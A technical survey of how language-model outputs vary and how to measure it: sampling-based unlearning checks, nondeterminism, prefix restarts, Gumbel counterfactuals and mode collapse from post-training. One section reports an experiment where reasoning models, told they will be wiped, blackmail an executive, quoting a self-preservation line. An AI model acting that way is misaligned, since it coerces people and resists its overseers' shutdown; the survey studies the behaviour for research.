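Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers who use it need to check that the unwanted continuations have disappeared. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that tests using a single greedy answer wrongly indicated that unlearning had succeeded. Evaluating the distribution of outputs showed more accurately what the model could still produce.

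Greedy decoding never produces an unwanted answer that is no longer the most likely one, but sampling can. An answer with a probability of 2% per run has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred runs. *Leak@k* (2025) shows that such an answer can depend on a single token. In its example, once the model samples the digit "1", the first token of a sensitive fact, it becomes much more confident in the rest, "3 years". The greedy run takes a different token at that point, so it doesn't show what would have followed the "1".

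*Leak@k* also criticises the remedy that Scholten and colleagues proposed, which adds an entropy term to the training objective to make the model more deterministic. The term reduces leaks partly by reducing variation in general. It would be better to remove the sensitive answer and keep the harmless alternatives, and checking for both requires sampling the model's continuations.

### Variation between nominally identical runs

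Runs can differ because of variation in the computation as well as deliberate randomness, a distinction Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) draw in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can make "butter" more probable. Greedy decoding then picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the text may change too. Operators can prevent this with software that fixes the order of operations, but it usually runs more slowly.

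In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and measured the average word overlap between pairs of answers. Subtracting that overlap from 1 gives an estimate of D, which was 0.11 at temperature 0 and 0.48 at temperature 0.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, run locally, the figures were 0.03 and 0.53. The study covers only two models and counts paraphrases as differences, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't establish it.

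The effect can be much larger for agents, which use tools over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, with ten runs per task for each of twelve configurations (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in overall score, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

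These scores also give a rough estimate of D for individual tasks, where d is 1 if one run solves the task and the other does not. If results on different tasks vary independently, the variance of the score over N tasks is D/(2N), with D averaged over the tasks. One configuration from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview with the agent software R2E-Gym, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points at temperature 0. With 500 tasks, D is 2 × 500 × 0.015², or about 0.22. Ten runs do not determine a standard deviation precisely, so D could well be 0.15 or 0.3. Two nominally identical runs still seem to have different outcomes on a substantial share of tasks, because of the tools and their timing as well as rounding.

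An operator who controls the random seed can separate these sources by running each seed twice. Let D_diff be the rate at which runs with different seeds disagree, and D_same the rate for runs with the same seed. The part due to the seed is

D_seed = D_diff − D_same

If runs with different seeds disagree 30% of the time and runs with the same seed disagree 4% of the time, the seed accounts for 26 percentage points of the disagreement.

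However, this subtraction can remove too much. A rounding error that moves a probability from 0.500 to 0.499 may change the continuation that a particular seed produces, but it hardly changes how often each answer appears over many runs. At ordinary temperatures, D_diff is therefore already close to the D implied by the model's probabilities, and rounding needs no correction. At temperature 0, that D is zero, so all the observed disagreement is unwanted. Unlike rounding errors, tool failures and unannounced model updates can add outcomes at any temperature.

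The safest control for a comparison before and after training is two batches of runs from the unchanged model, collected on the same hardware and software that will serve the trained one. The difference between the batches shows how large a change chance and infrastructure alone can produce.

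## Restarting a run partway to see what else could have happened

Several complete runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not where in the text the variation arises. To find out, a researcher can keep the beginning of a run, called the prefix, and have the model generate the rest many times. If restarts from one point give a mixture of answers and restarts from a few tokens later all give the same one, the tokens in between determined the answer.

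The toy models B and C both always answer X on their own. If someone restarts them with R as the first token, B still answers X, but C answers Y. Restarting can therefore show whether a model that has stopped giving an answer would still give it after a token it no longer writes on its own.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues turned restarting into a systematic method. They first had the model generate one complete answer, the base path, by greedy decoding. At every position, they listed up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. For each one, they kept the earlier text unchanged, added the token, and sampled 30 completions. A second language model then extracted the final answer from each completion.

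For each position t and token w, the completions give an outcome distribution o(t, w). The outcome distribution of the position is the average over tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

o(t) = Σ_w p(w) o(t, w)

Suppose the next token is "9" with probability 0.6 or "8" with probability 0.4, and the final answer is X in 90% of completions after "9" and 10% after "8". Before this token is chosen, the probability of X is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the original run takes "9", the probability of X rises to 0.90 after that token.

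The published formula also weights each sampled completion by its probability. Sampling already produces likely completions more often, so this counts their probability twice. Suppose answer X is always worded the same way and has probability 0.5, while answer Y can be worded in 50 ways, each with probability 0.01. Each answer makes up about half of the samples, but the extra weighting raises X's share to about 98%. If the experiments used the published formula, answers with a fixed wording would look more dominant than they are.

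Bigelow and colleagues then test for forks in two ways, the first of which is to look for abrupt changes along the base path. They reduce the outcome distributions to a single series, the distance between o(t) and the initial distribution o(0), and fit it with straight segments separated by jumps. They count a path as having a change point if the data favour at least one jump over none by a factor of more than 9. This series can miss some forks. If three answers start out equally likely, a distribution with 60% on X is as far from the start as one with 60% on Y, so a switch between them does not change the series.

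The other test, survival analysis, considers the tokens that the base path did not take. At each position, the hazard h(t) is the total probability of alternatives that would move the outcome distribution by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, their threshold of 0.6 is a shift of at least 42 percentage points. The survival rate is the probability of getting through the whole path without sampling such a token:

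S = ∏ₜ (1 − h(t))

Small hazards add up. With a hazard of 1% at each of 150 positions, S is 0.22. (The paper prints a different formula, 1 − ∏ h(t), which would rise along the path, but it describes survival rates that fall.)

### Forks in GPT-3.5

The experiments used GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Paths with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% | 0.20 |
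| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

Some of these forks are unsurprising, such as those on LastLetter, where the outcome often stays open until the model spells out the answer. In a more interesting case, from HotpotQA, restarts from the beginning most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model named the wrong actress, Mia Sara, in its first step of reasoning, and nearly every restart from then on gave her as the answer. In a GSM8K problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

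The survival rates are harder to interpret. Bigelow and colleagues describe the CoinFlip answers as certain from the start, and the task has no change points. Yet its survival rate is only 0.20. The extra weighting could explain this, because one unusual completion with a high probability could outweigh the other 29. The calculation also treats each substitution separately and then returns to the base path, whereas a real run that takes a harmless alternative continues on a different path. The change points are stronger evidence that forks exist, although they come from one older model.

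A token's probability did little to identify forks. Its correlation with the probability of a change point was close to zero and slightly positive, so forks were not simply unlikely tokens that sent the model off course. Token entropy can mislead too. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses 16 completions from each of many points in a reasoning chain to estimate how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from there. In the chain it presents in full, six of the ten points selected by entropy were in a final stretch where every completion was correct and only the wording was uncertain. This is a single illustrative case, but such a failure is to be expected if wording contributes most of the entropy.

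### What one path costs

Suppose a base path has 200 positions, with five tokens to try at each, 30 completions per token and 100 remaining tokens on average. The total is

200 × 5 × 30 × 100 = 3,000,000 tokens

for one path from one prompt. Ten complete runs, enough for a rough estimate of D, take 2,000. Bigelow and colleagues report about one million tokens per path, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's price. They also found that 10 to 20 completions per token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30, so the experiments could have cost half as much.

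The number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the text's length, because a text twice as long has twice as many positions to restart from and twice as many tokens left to generate from each. With the same settings, a reasoning chain of 4,200 tokens would require generating about 1.3 billion tokens.

Restarting only at promising points reduces computation. A probe that predicts the outcome distribution could help find these points, though restarts would still be needed to check its predictions. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses entropy to choose forks on a greedy path and samples only from those forks. Across three reasoning models, its majority votes were about as accurate as votes over complete runs and used 7–30% fewer tokens. The method is useful for getting answers, but sampling from a few chosen forks does not show how often the model would have reached them.

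### Restarting at sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted reasoning models at sentences instead of tokens. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain of thought that ended in the correct answer and one that did not. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes about 30 million tokens per chain.

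One method measures a sentence's importance by comparing continuations that keep it with continuations that start just before it, where the model writes a replacement. Because the replacement is often a paraphrase, which would hide the sentence's effect, the method uses only replacements whose embedding similarity to the original is below the median for all pairs of sentences. The importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. If 80% of continuations are correct with the sentence and 30% without it, the importance is 0.58 in natural logarithms. Chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.01 on average between two groups of 100 continuations drawn from the same even split of correct and incorrect answers.

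In one chain, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four and was working towards an answer of 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. Expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and most continuations from there reached the correct answer, 19.

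An older method interrupts the chain after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. It missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model could not yet give the right answer at that point. Across all the chains, forced answers made calculations look most important, while restarts gave more weight to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step. The methods can disagree because a calculation may be necessary for the answer even though an earlier plan had already made it almost certain to happen. A probe trained to read the model's current best answer could also miss the importance of sentences that come before the model can answer correctly.

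### Stated reasons and steps that return

Macar and colleagues use restarts to test whether the reasons in a chain of thought cause what the model does. In their main scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair, and in some runs it threatens to expose him. The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

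Some of these chains contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". If such statements cause the blackmail, removing them should make it less common. But the model may express the same idea later, so a single removal is not enough. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the sentence in the new continuation that most closely matches the removed one. If the match is close enough, they restart from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. To measure the sentence's effect, they compare the original with continuations in which the idea never reappears.

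In all four models, statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect on the outcome, measured by KL divergence, was about 0.001–0.003. From an even split, 0.002 would be a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects and were harder to remove. Without the check for returning ideas, all categories had looked about equally important.

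The result for plans may be partly an artefact of this check. Suppose a sentence stating a plan to blackmail has no effect, and half of the continuations end in blackmail with or without it. A model that commits blackmail will nearly always write down such a plan at some point. Keeping only the continuations in which no similar plan appears would then leave almost no blackmail, so the sentence would seem decisive. The result for self-preservation is more reliable, because this selection would tend to exaggerate an effect, and the measured effect was still close to zero.

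Macar and colleagues do not regard the null result as definitive. Deleting a sentence about survival leaves the news of the wipe in the prompt, and a motive could affect the hidden states without appearing in the text. The experiment shows that these statements made little difference to what the models did next, but it does not rule out that the models had such a motive.

### Edited text and resampled text

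Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences included expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different run of the same model. For resampling, the researchers generated candidate sentences at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning.

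Most inserted sentences hardly changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. Resampled sentences had larger effects and for some targets eliminated the behaviour entirely. A comparison of the text just before and after each insertion shows a smaller difference:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifts | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifts |
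|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

If a person types exactly the tokens that the model would have sampled, the hidden states and all later probabilities are the same, so the origin of a sentence cannot matter in itself. The difference in effect between handwritten and sampled sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit the context. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can have little effect on what follows, while a doubt that the model generates at that point is more likely to concern the plan in progress. Matching sentences by broad meaning does not control for this. So a handwritten edit that fails to change the run does not show that the model had no alternative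 at that point.

A further experiment suggests that alternatives can also disappear gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied progressively longer parts of each chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each part. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the chain, so a search for one decisive sentence would miss this change.

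### Which prefix the result applies to

Once a researcher has chosen a prefix, restarting gives an unbiased estimate of what the model does from there. Let q(x) be the probability of answer X given prefix x. Each fresh continuation is a draw from the distribution that defines q(x), so the expected share of X among n of them is also q(x):

E[(number of continuations ending in X)/n] = q(x)

Pairs of continuations also give an unbiased estimate of D from the end of the prefix onward. How the researcher chose the prefix doesn't matter, as long as the continuations are new.

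The choice of prefix does matter for conclusions about the prompt. Suppose a model starts with L or R, each with probability 0.5, and then answers X with probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R. Overall, X has a probability of 0.5. Now take only runs that ended in X. Of these, 90% started with L, so restarts after the first token give X with an average probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

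Each restart estimate is right for its own prefix, but the estimates average 0.82 instead of 0.5. The average would be right if the base runs were a random sample of all runs. Restarting from runs that ended in Y gives an average of 0.18, and an equal mixture of the two groups gives 0.5.

The blackmail chains were selected because they ended in blackmail. Restarts from them can show which sentences mattered in those chains, but not how often the scenario leads to blackmail or what prevents it in other runs. Bogdan and colleagues used one correct and one incorrect chain per problem, which gives correct and incorrect chains equal weight. For a problem that the model solves 25% of the time, the correct chain would need a weight of 0.25 and the incorrect chain 0.75 to represent the model's usual behaviour. A greedy base path is not a random run either, because it takes the most likely token at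 each step.

Macar and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their experiment on job candidates. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and variant of the candidate's name, regardless of the decision, and restarted only once from each sentence. One restart gives little information about a single sentence, so they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged within each group. For the same number of continuations, this method shows the model's usual reasoning better, though it describes any one chain less precisely.

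Picking the sentence with the largest measured effect introduces another error. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 throughout a chain of 144 sentences. If two groups of 100 continuations are compared at each sentence, the difference in how often they reach that answer will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points by chance. The largest of the 144 differences will typically be around 20 points, even though no sentence had any effect. Measuring the effect again with new continuations from the chosen sentence, rather than the ones used to select it, would expose the mistake.

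### What this run would have said

Restarting with fresh randomness shows what tends to happen after a given prefix. It doesn't show what this particular run would have said if one word had been different and the random draws had stayed the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) stresses this distinction, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Fresh restarts after a change show the effect of an intervention, while a counterfactual in Pearl's sense also keeps the random noise that produced the original text.

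*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and restarts the model from there with fresh sampling noise, the answer may go on to thank the user for asking. With the original noise, the answer continues that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the first answer.

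To reuse the noise, the sampler has to keep it separate from the probabilities. The Gumbel-max method does this by giving every token v a score,

score(v) = log p(v) + g(v), where g(v) = −log(−log u(v))

and u(v) is a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each token. The sampler picks the token with the highest score. Noise of this form follows a Gumbel distribution, and with it each token wins with exactly its probability p(v).

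Suppose the tokens are "blue", "green" and "red", and their random numbers are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. Changing an earlier word gives the tokens new probabilities but leaves their random numbers the same.

| Token | Noise | Original probability | Original score | New probability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.087 | 0.5 | −0.606 | 0.2 | −1.522 |
| green | 1.031 | 0.3 | **−0.173** | 0.3 | **−0.173** |
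| red | 0.367 | 0.2 | −1.243 | 0.5 | −0.327 |

"Green" wins both times, although "red" is the most likely token after the change. A larger change can make "red" win. If the new probabilities were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, "red" would score 0.010 and "green" −1.272.

To repeat a run in this way, an operator has to store the state of the random number generator at each step. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the initial seed is not enough, because a restart with a longer input would use the random numbers at different positions. If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues sample it from the values for which each observed token wins. In the example, many noise values are consistent with "green". Across those values, "green" would win again after the change with probability 0.77 and "red" with probability 0.23. With a fresh draw, the probability of "green" would be only 0.30.

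"Blue" cannot be chosen in this case because its probability fell while that of "green" stayed the same. Under this property, called counterfactual stability, the result never switches to a token whose probability fell relative to the original token's. This tends to keep the new text close to the old one. When Chatzi and colleagues replaced random words in the answers to 2,000 prompts, the text after the replacement was closer to the original with the same noise than with fresh noise, for both models they tested.

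Ravfogel and colleagues use the method to compare a model before and after a change to its weights. In one test they edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated unrelated sentences with the original noise. The new sentences still differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance. Of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit. Because the noise is shared, differences between the paired texts come from the edit. But such pairs do not measure D, because if the weights and the prompt stay the same, the second text is identical to the first, however much independent runs would differ.

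Another objection is that samplers with identical probabilities can give different counterfactuals, as *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows. Suppose four options have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. A sampler lays them end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number and picks the option on which it falls. If it picked option 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. Now the probabilities change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the options are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number falls on option 3. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it falls on option 4. Both orders give the right probabilities before and after the change, so no amount of sampled text can show which order gives the correct counterfactual.

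The Gumbel-max method rules out the switch to option 3, whose probability fell. This makes the method plausible but isn't evidence that a system works that way. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice on the grounds that the method is simple and has long been used in models of human decisions. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) instead propose choosing the sampler that gives the least variable estimates of an effect. They offer this as a practical criterion and do not claim that it finds the true sampler.

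How much the objection matters depends on what the operator knows. If the operator has the sampling software and the stored random state, the counterfactual for that system has a definite answer, though it may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the vocabulary. An operator who has only the text must rely on an assumption. That assumption is larger when a person wrote the text, as in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses recovered noise to generate alternative versions of student writing. Restarts with fresh noise are better for measuring which alternatives a model has. They avoid the problem because every correct sampler gives the same distribution of continuations.

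### When the run acts on the world

All these methods assume that the researcher can return to the prefix. For text, this takes only a copy of the tokens. An agent that uses tools also changes files, databases and accounts, so a restart has to restore those as well. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for software engineering agents by using environments that can be copied at a chosen step. It tries alternative actions from the copies and uses the results to train the agent.

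Even there, restarts take so much compute that the method can try them at only some steps. By default, it tries one alternative at each of four steps. Agents trained this way solved 36.2% of 500 test tasks, compared with 35.0% for agents trained with all four alternatives at a single step. This difference is too small to show which way of spreading restarts is better, because each configuration was trained only once and a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

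Outside such an environment, an agent may take actions that restarting the run doesn't undo, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. Researchers can't make the recipient forget the email to see how they would have reacted to a different one. They can reuse recorded tool outputs only until the new run takes an action that the old one did not. After that, they have to simulate the responses. The blackmail experiments avoided this problem because the emails were part of the prompt and the model's reply went only to a judge.

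An operator can still save the context before each action and sample the next action many times without carrying any out. If 97 of 100 sampled actions are requests for a person's approval and three are commands to delete the file, the operator learns that the model might delete the file before it does so. The samples estimate the distribution over the next action, but not over the final outcome, which depends on how the environment responds.

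## How training removes alternatives while single answers stay good

The best-documented cause of a model losing alternative continuations is post-training, the tuning that turns a pretrained (base) model into an assistant. It has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers and learns from their scores.

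### Why rewarding good answers concentrates probability

RL often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀ is the starting distribution, p is the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the p that maximises this for a finite set of options:

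p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives three acceptable answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the values of exp(reward/β) are about 22,026, 2,981 and 148. The table shows the result for this setting and two weaker ones, where D is the chance that two runs give different answers.

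| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| β = 1 | 0.483 | 0.297 | 0.220 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.655 | 0.252 | 0.093 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.092 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first answer's reward minus the second's. With Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4. If the second answer starts out three-quarters as likely as the first, it ends up about a tenth as likely, although it is nearly as good.

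*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Without the penalty, the best policy in the example always gives the first answer. The paper's method instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the example, these would be 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22, with a D of 0.64. When some answers really are better, this variety lowers the average reward, which in the example would be only 0.82.

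Correct answers that earn equal rewards can still end up with very different probabilities. Suppose a model starts with a correct answer X at 0.20, another correct answer Y at 0.02, and wrong answers sharing the remaining 0.78. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, training at β = 0.1 brings X to 0.91 and Y to 0.09. The wrong answers almost vanish, but X is still ten times as likely as Y. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies weak regularisation and equal rewards as common settings in which the target distribution itself is concentrated, so better optimisation would not make the answers more varied.

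The rewards may also favour common answers directly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that the people who compare answers for preference data tend to favour familiar text. Suppose this bias adds α log p₀(y) to the reward, so answers that are more likely under the base model get a higher reward. Among equally good answers, the optimal probability of each is then proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and the probabilities of three equally good answers change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13. D falls from 0.66 to 0.42.

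### Which stage loses the most

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity across 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks at temperature 0.6 and measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers.

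The Think series learns from reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct series continues training from Think's SFT stage on examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero applies RL to the base model without SFT or DPO. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Series | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
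| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The formula for reward training therefore explains only part of the loss. The largest drop comes from imitation, before the model receives any reward, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of answers from the two teachers. Think's RL stage, which had no KL penalty, recovered a little diversity. Rewards can still have a large effect on particular tasks. The RL stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. The series differ in data and starting points, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

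Creative writing is the clearest case of erasure in this study. The average distance between two stories fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both Think and Instruct. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Even measuring several outputs together may not reveal the change. A score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think, because its stories varied more in vocabulary while becoming more alike in meaning.

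### How narrow the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and measured repetition on 100 of them. The main results cover 25 models, with 50 responses per query from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to a query was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

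These figures probably overstate the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but its size is uncertain. The study has no human responses to the same queries, so it is unclear how much repetition to expect. It also does not compare models with their base versions, so its results cannot show how much of the repetition comes from post-training.

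*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for a single word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and ran each prompt eight times per model. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all responses. Oak made up 95% of trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of responses to "Pick a word". Parikh also compared 20 categories with people's first answers in an older psychological survey, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. In the survey, 31% of people named an oak first. The comparison is rough because those people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

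The pooled shares do not give D for any one model, since each model could repeat a different answer. Parikh also sampled 20 answers per prompt at each training stage of some open models. The average entropy of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 after SFT, then to 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after RL. The largest drop also came at SFT in the two smaller series with intermediate versions. Part of the drop at SFT comes from learning to answer at all, because the base models had to continue raw text.

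Post-training does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories. DeepSeek v3.2, a product of further training on the same model line, did so in only 7.

### What scores for single outputs can register

Bajaj argues that no quality metric that scores one output at a time can detect this kind of collapse, because the remaining outputs are good. During training, the reward rises and the KL divergence from the starting model levels off, as they would without collapse. Detecting the collapse requires a measure of the distribution, such as diversity across outputs.

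In the three-answer example, the reward is a score for single outputs, and its average rises from 0.79 to 0.98, as developers want. A model with 50 equally likely answers, each with a reward of 0.98, would have the same average reward but a D of 0.98 instead of 0.17. If all the answers are equally good, the average stays the same however many of them disappear. Bajaj's argument is therefore right about quality scores.

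Training can change the average of other scores for single outputs. In the example, a score that gives 1 to the first answer and 0 to the rest rises from an average of 0.40 to 0.90. Whenever training changes the distribution of answers, the average of some score of this kind also changes, but it is hard to choose that score without knowing which answers training will remove.

Using scores based on probabilities requires less foresight. In the example, the average surprisal of an answer under the model itself equals the entropy of the answers, which falls from 1.57 to 0.48 bits. Average surprisal works well here only because each answer has a single wording. The KL divergence is also the average of a score for single outputs, log(p(y)/p₀(y)), and rises from 0 to 0.88 bits. It would also rise if training made the answers more varied, so a rise shows that the distribution has changed but not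 that it has narrowed.

Parikh's main score can be computed without access to the model's probabilities. It measures each answer's surprisal under the pooled answers of all the other models, so a common answer such as "oak" scores low and a rare tree scores high. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average score fell from 5.88 bits for the base model to 2.44 after SFT and 2.15 after RL. Across the 105 models, the average score correlated at 0.85 with the number of distinct answers a model gave in eight tries.

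However, this score measures how conventional the answers are, not how much they vary. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. Its answers did not vary, but each gets a high score because other models usually name cheddar.

### Erased or rarely sampled

An alternative that no longer appears may still have some probability. In the formula for the optimum, exp(r(y)/β) is always positive, so every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the KL penalty prevents collapse to a single answer. That is literally true, but the remaining probabilities can be very small. The third answer in the example has a probability of 0.0046, so an observer would need about 650 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A user who regenerates the answer ten times would probably not see it.

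Parikh's evidence suggests that SFT mostly amplifies preferences that the base model already had. For each category, the census compared the probabilities of about six common answers. Base models ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that percentage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT did increase that answer's share of the candidates' total probability, from 0.44 to 0.58. One exception is "serendipity", which the same base model never gave in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word". After SFT, the model gave it 14% of the time, and later stages reduced this to 2%.

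*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and identified two obstacles to varied answers. The first is poor shape calibration, where the model puts too much probability on a few valid tokens and too little on other valid ones. The second is poor order calibration, where some valid tokens rank below invalid ones, so any cutoff that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must either drop valid tokens or admit invalid ones.

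When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the only problem was shape, meaning how it distributed probability among tokens. One test used a cutoff based on how many next tokens were valid at each step, but not on which ones. At the best setting, the model produced all the states equally often and nothing else. It therefore still ranked the alternatives at the top, but gave them too little probability.

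Stories were harder because valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the list, so the researchers had another language model judge which tokens could lead to valid text. Restricting just the first two steps to those tokens raised the average distance in meaning between outputs from 0.25 to 0.40. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, but the increase suggests the model could still write stories it rarely started. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not establish which stage of training causes either problem.

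Small imbalances at each token can add up to a large loss of variety over a whole text. One theorem assumes that all valid tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly every output must be valid, the effective number of valid outputs is at most about 2⁻ᵐ of the total number of valid outputs, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice. With ten such steps, this is less than 0.1%.

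Raising the temperature may not bring the alternatives back. In the three-answer example, a temperature of 2 would raise D among the answers from 0.17 to 0.43. But if 50,000 nonsense tokens also equally shared a total probability of 0.001, their total would grow to about 84% at that temperature, because the square root of a tiny probability is much larger than the probability itself.

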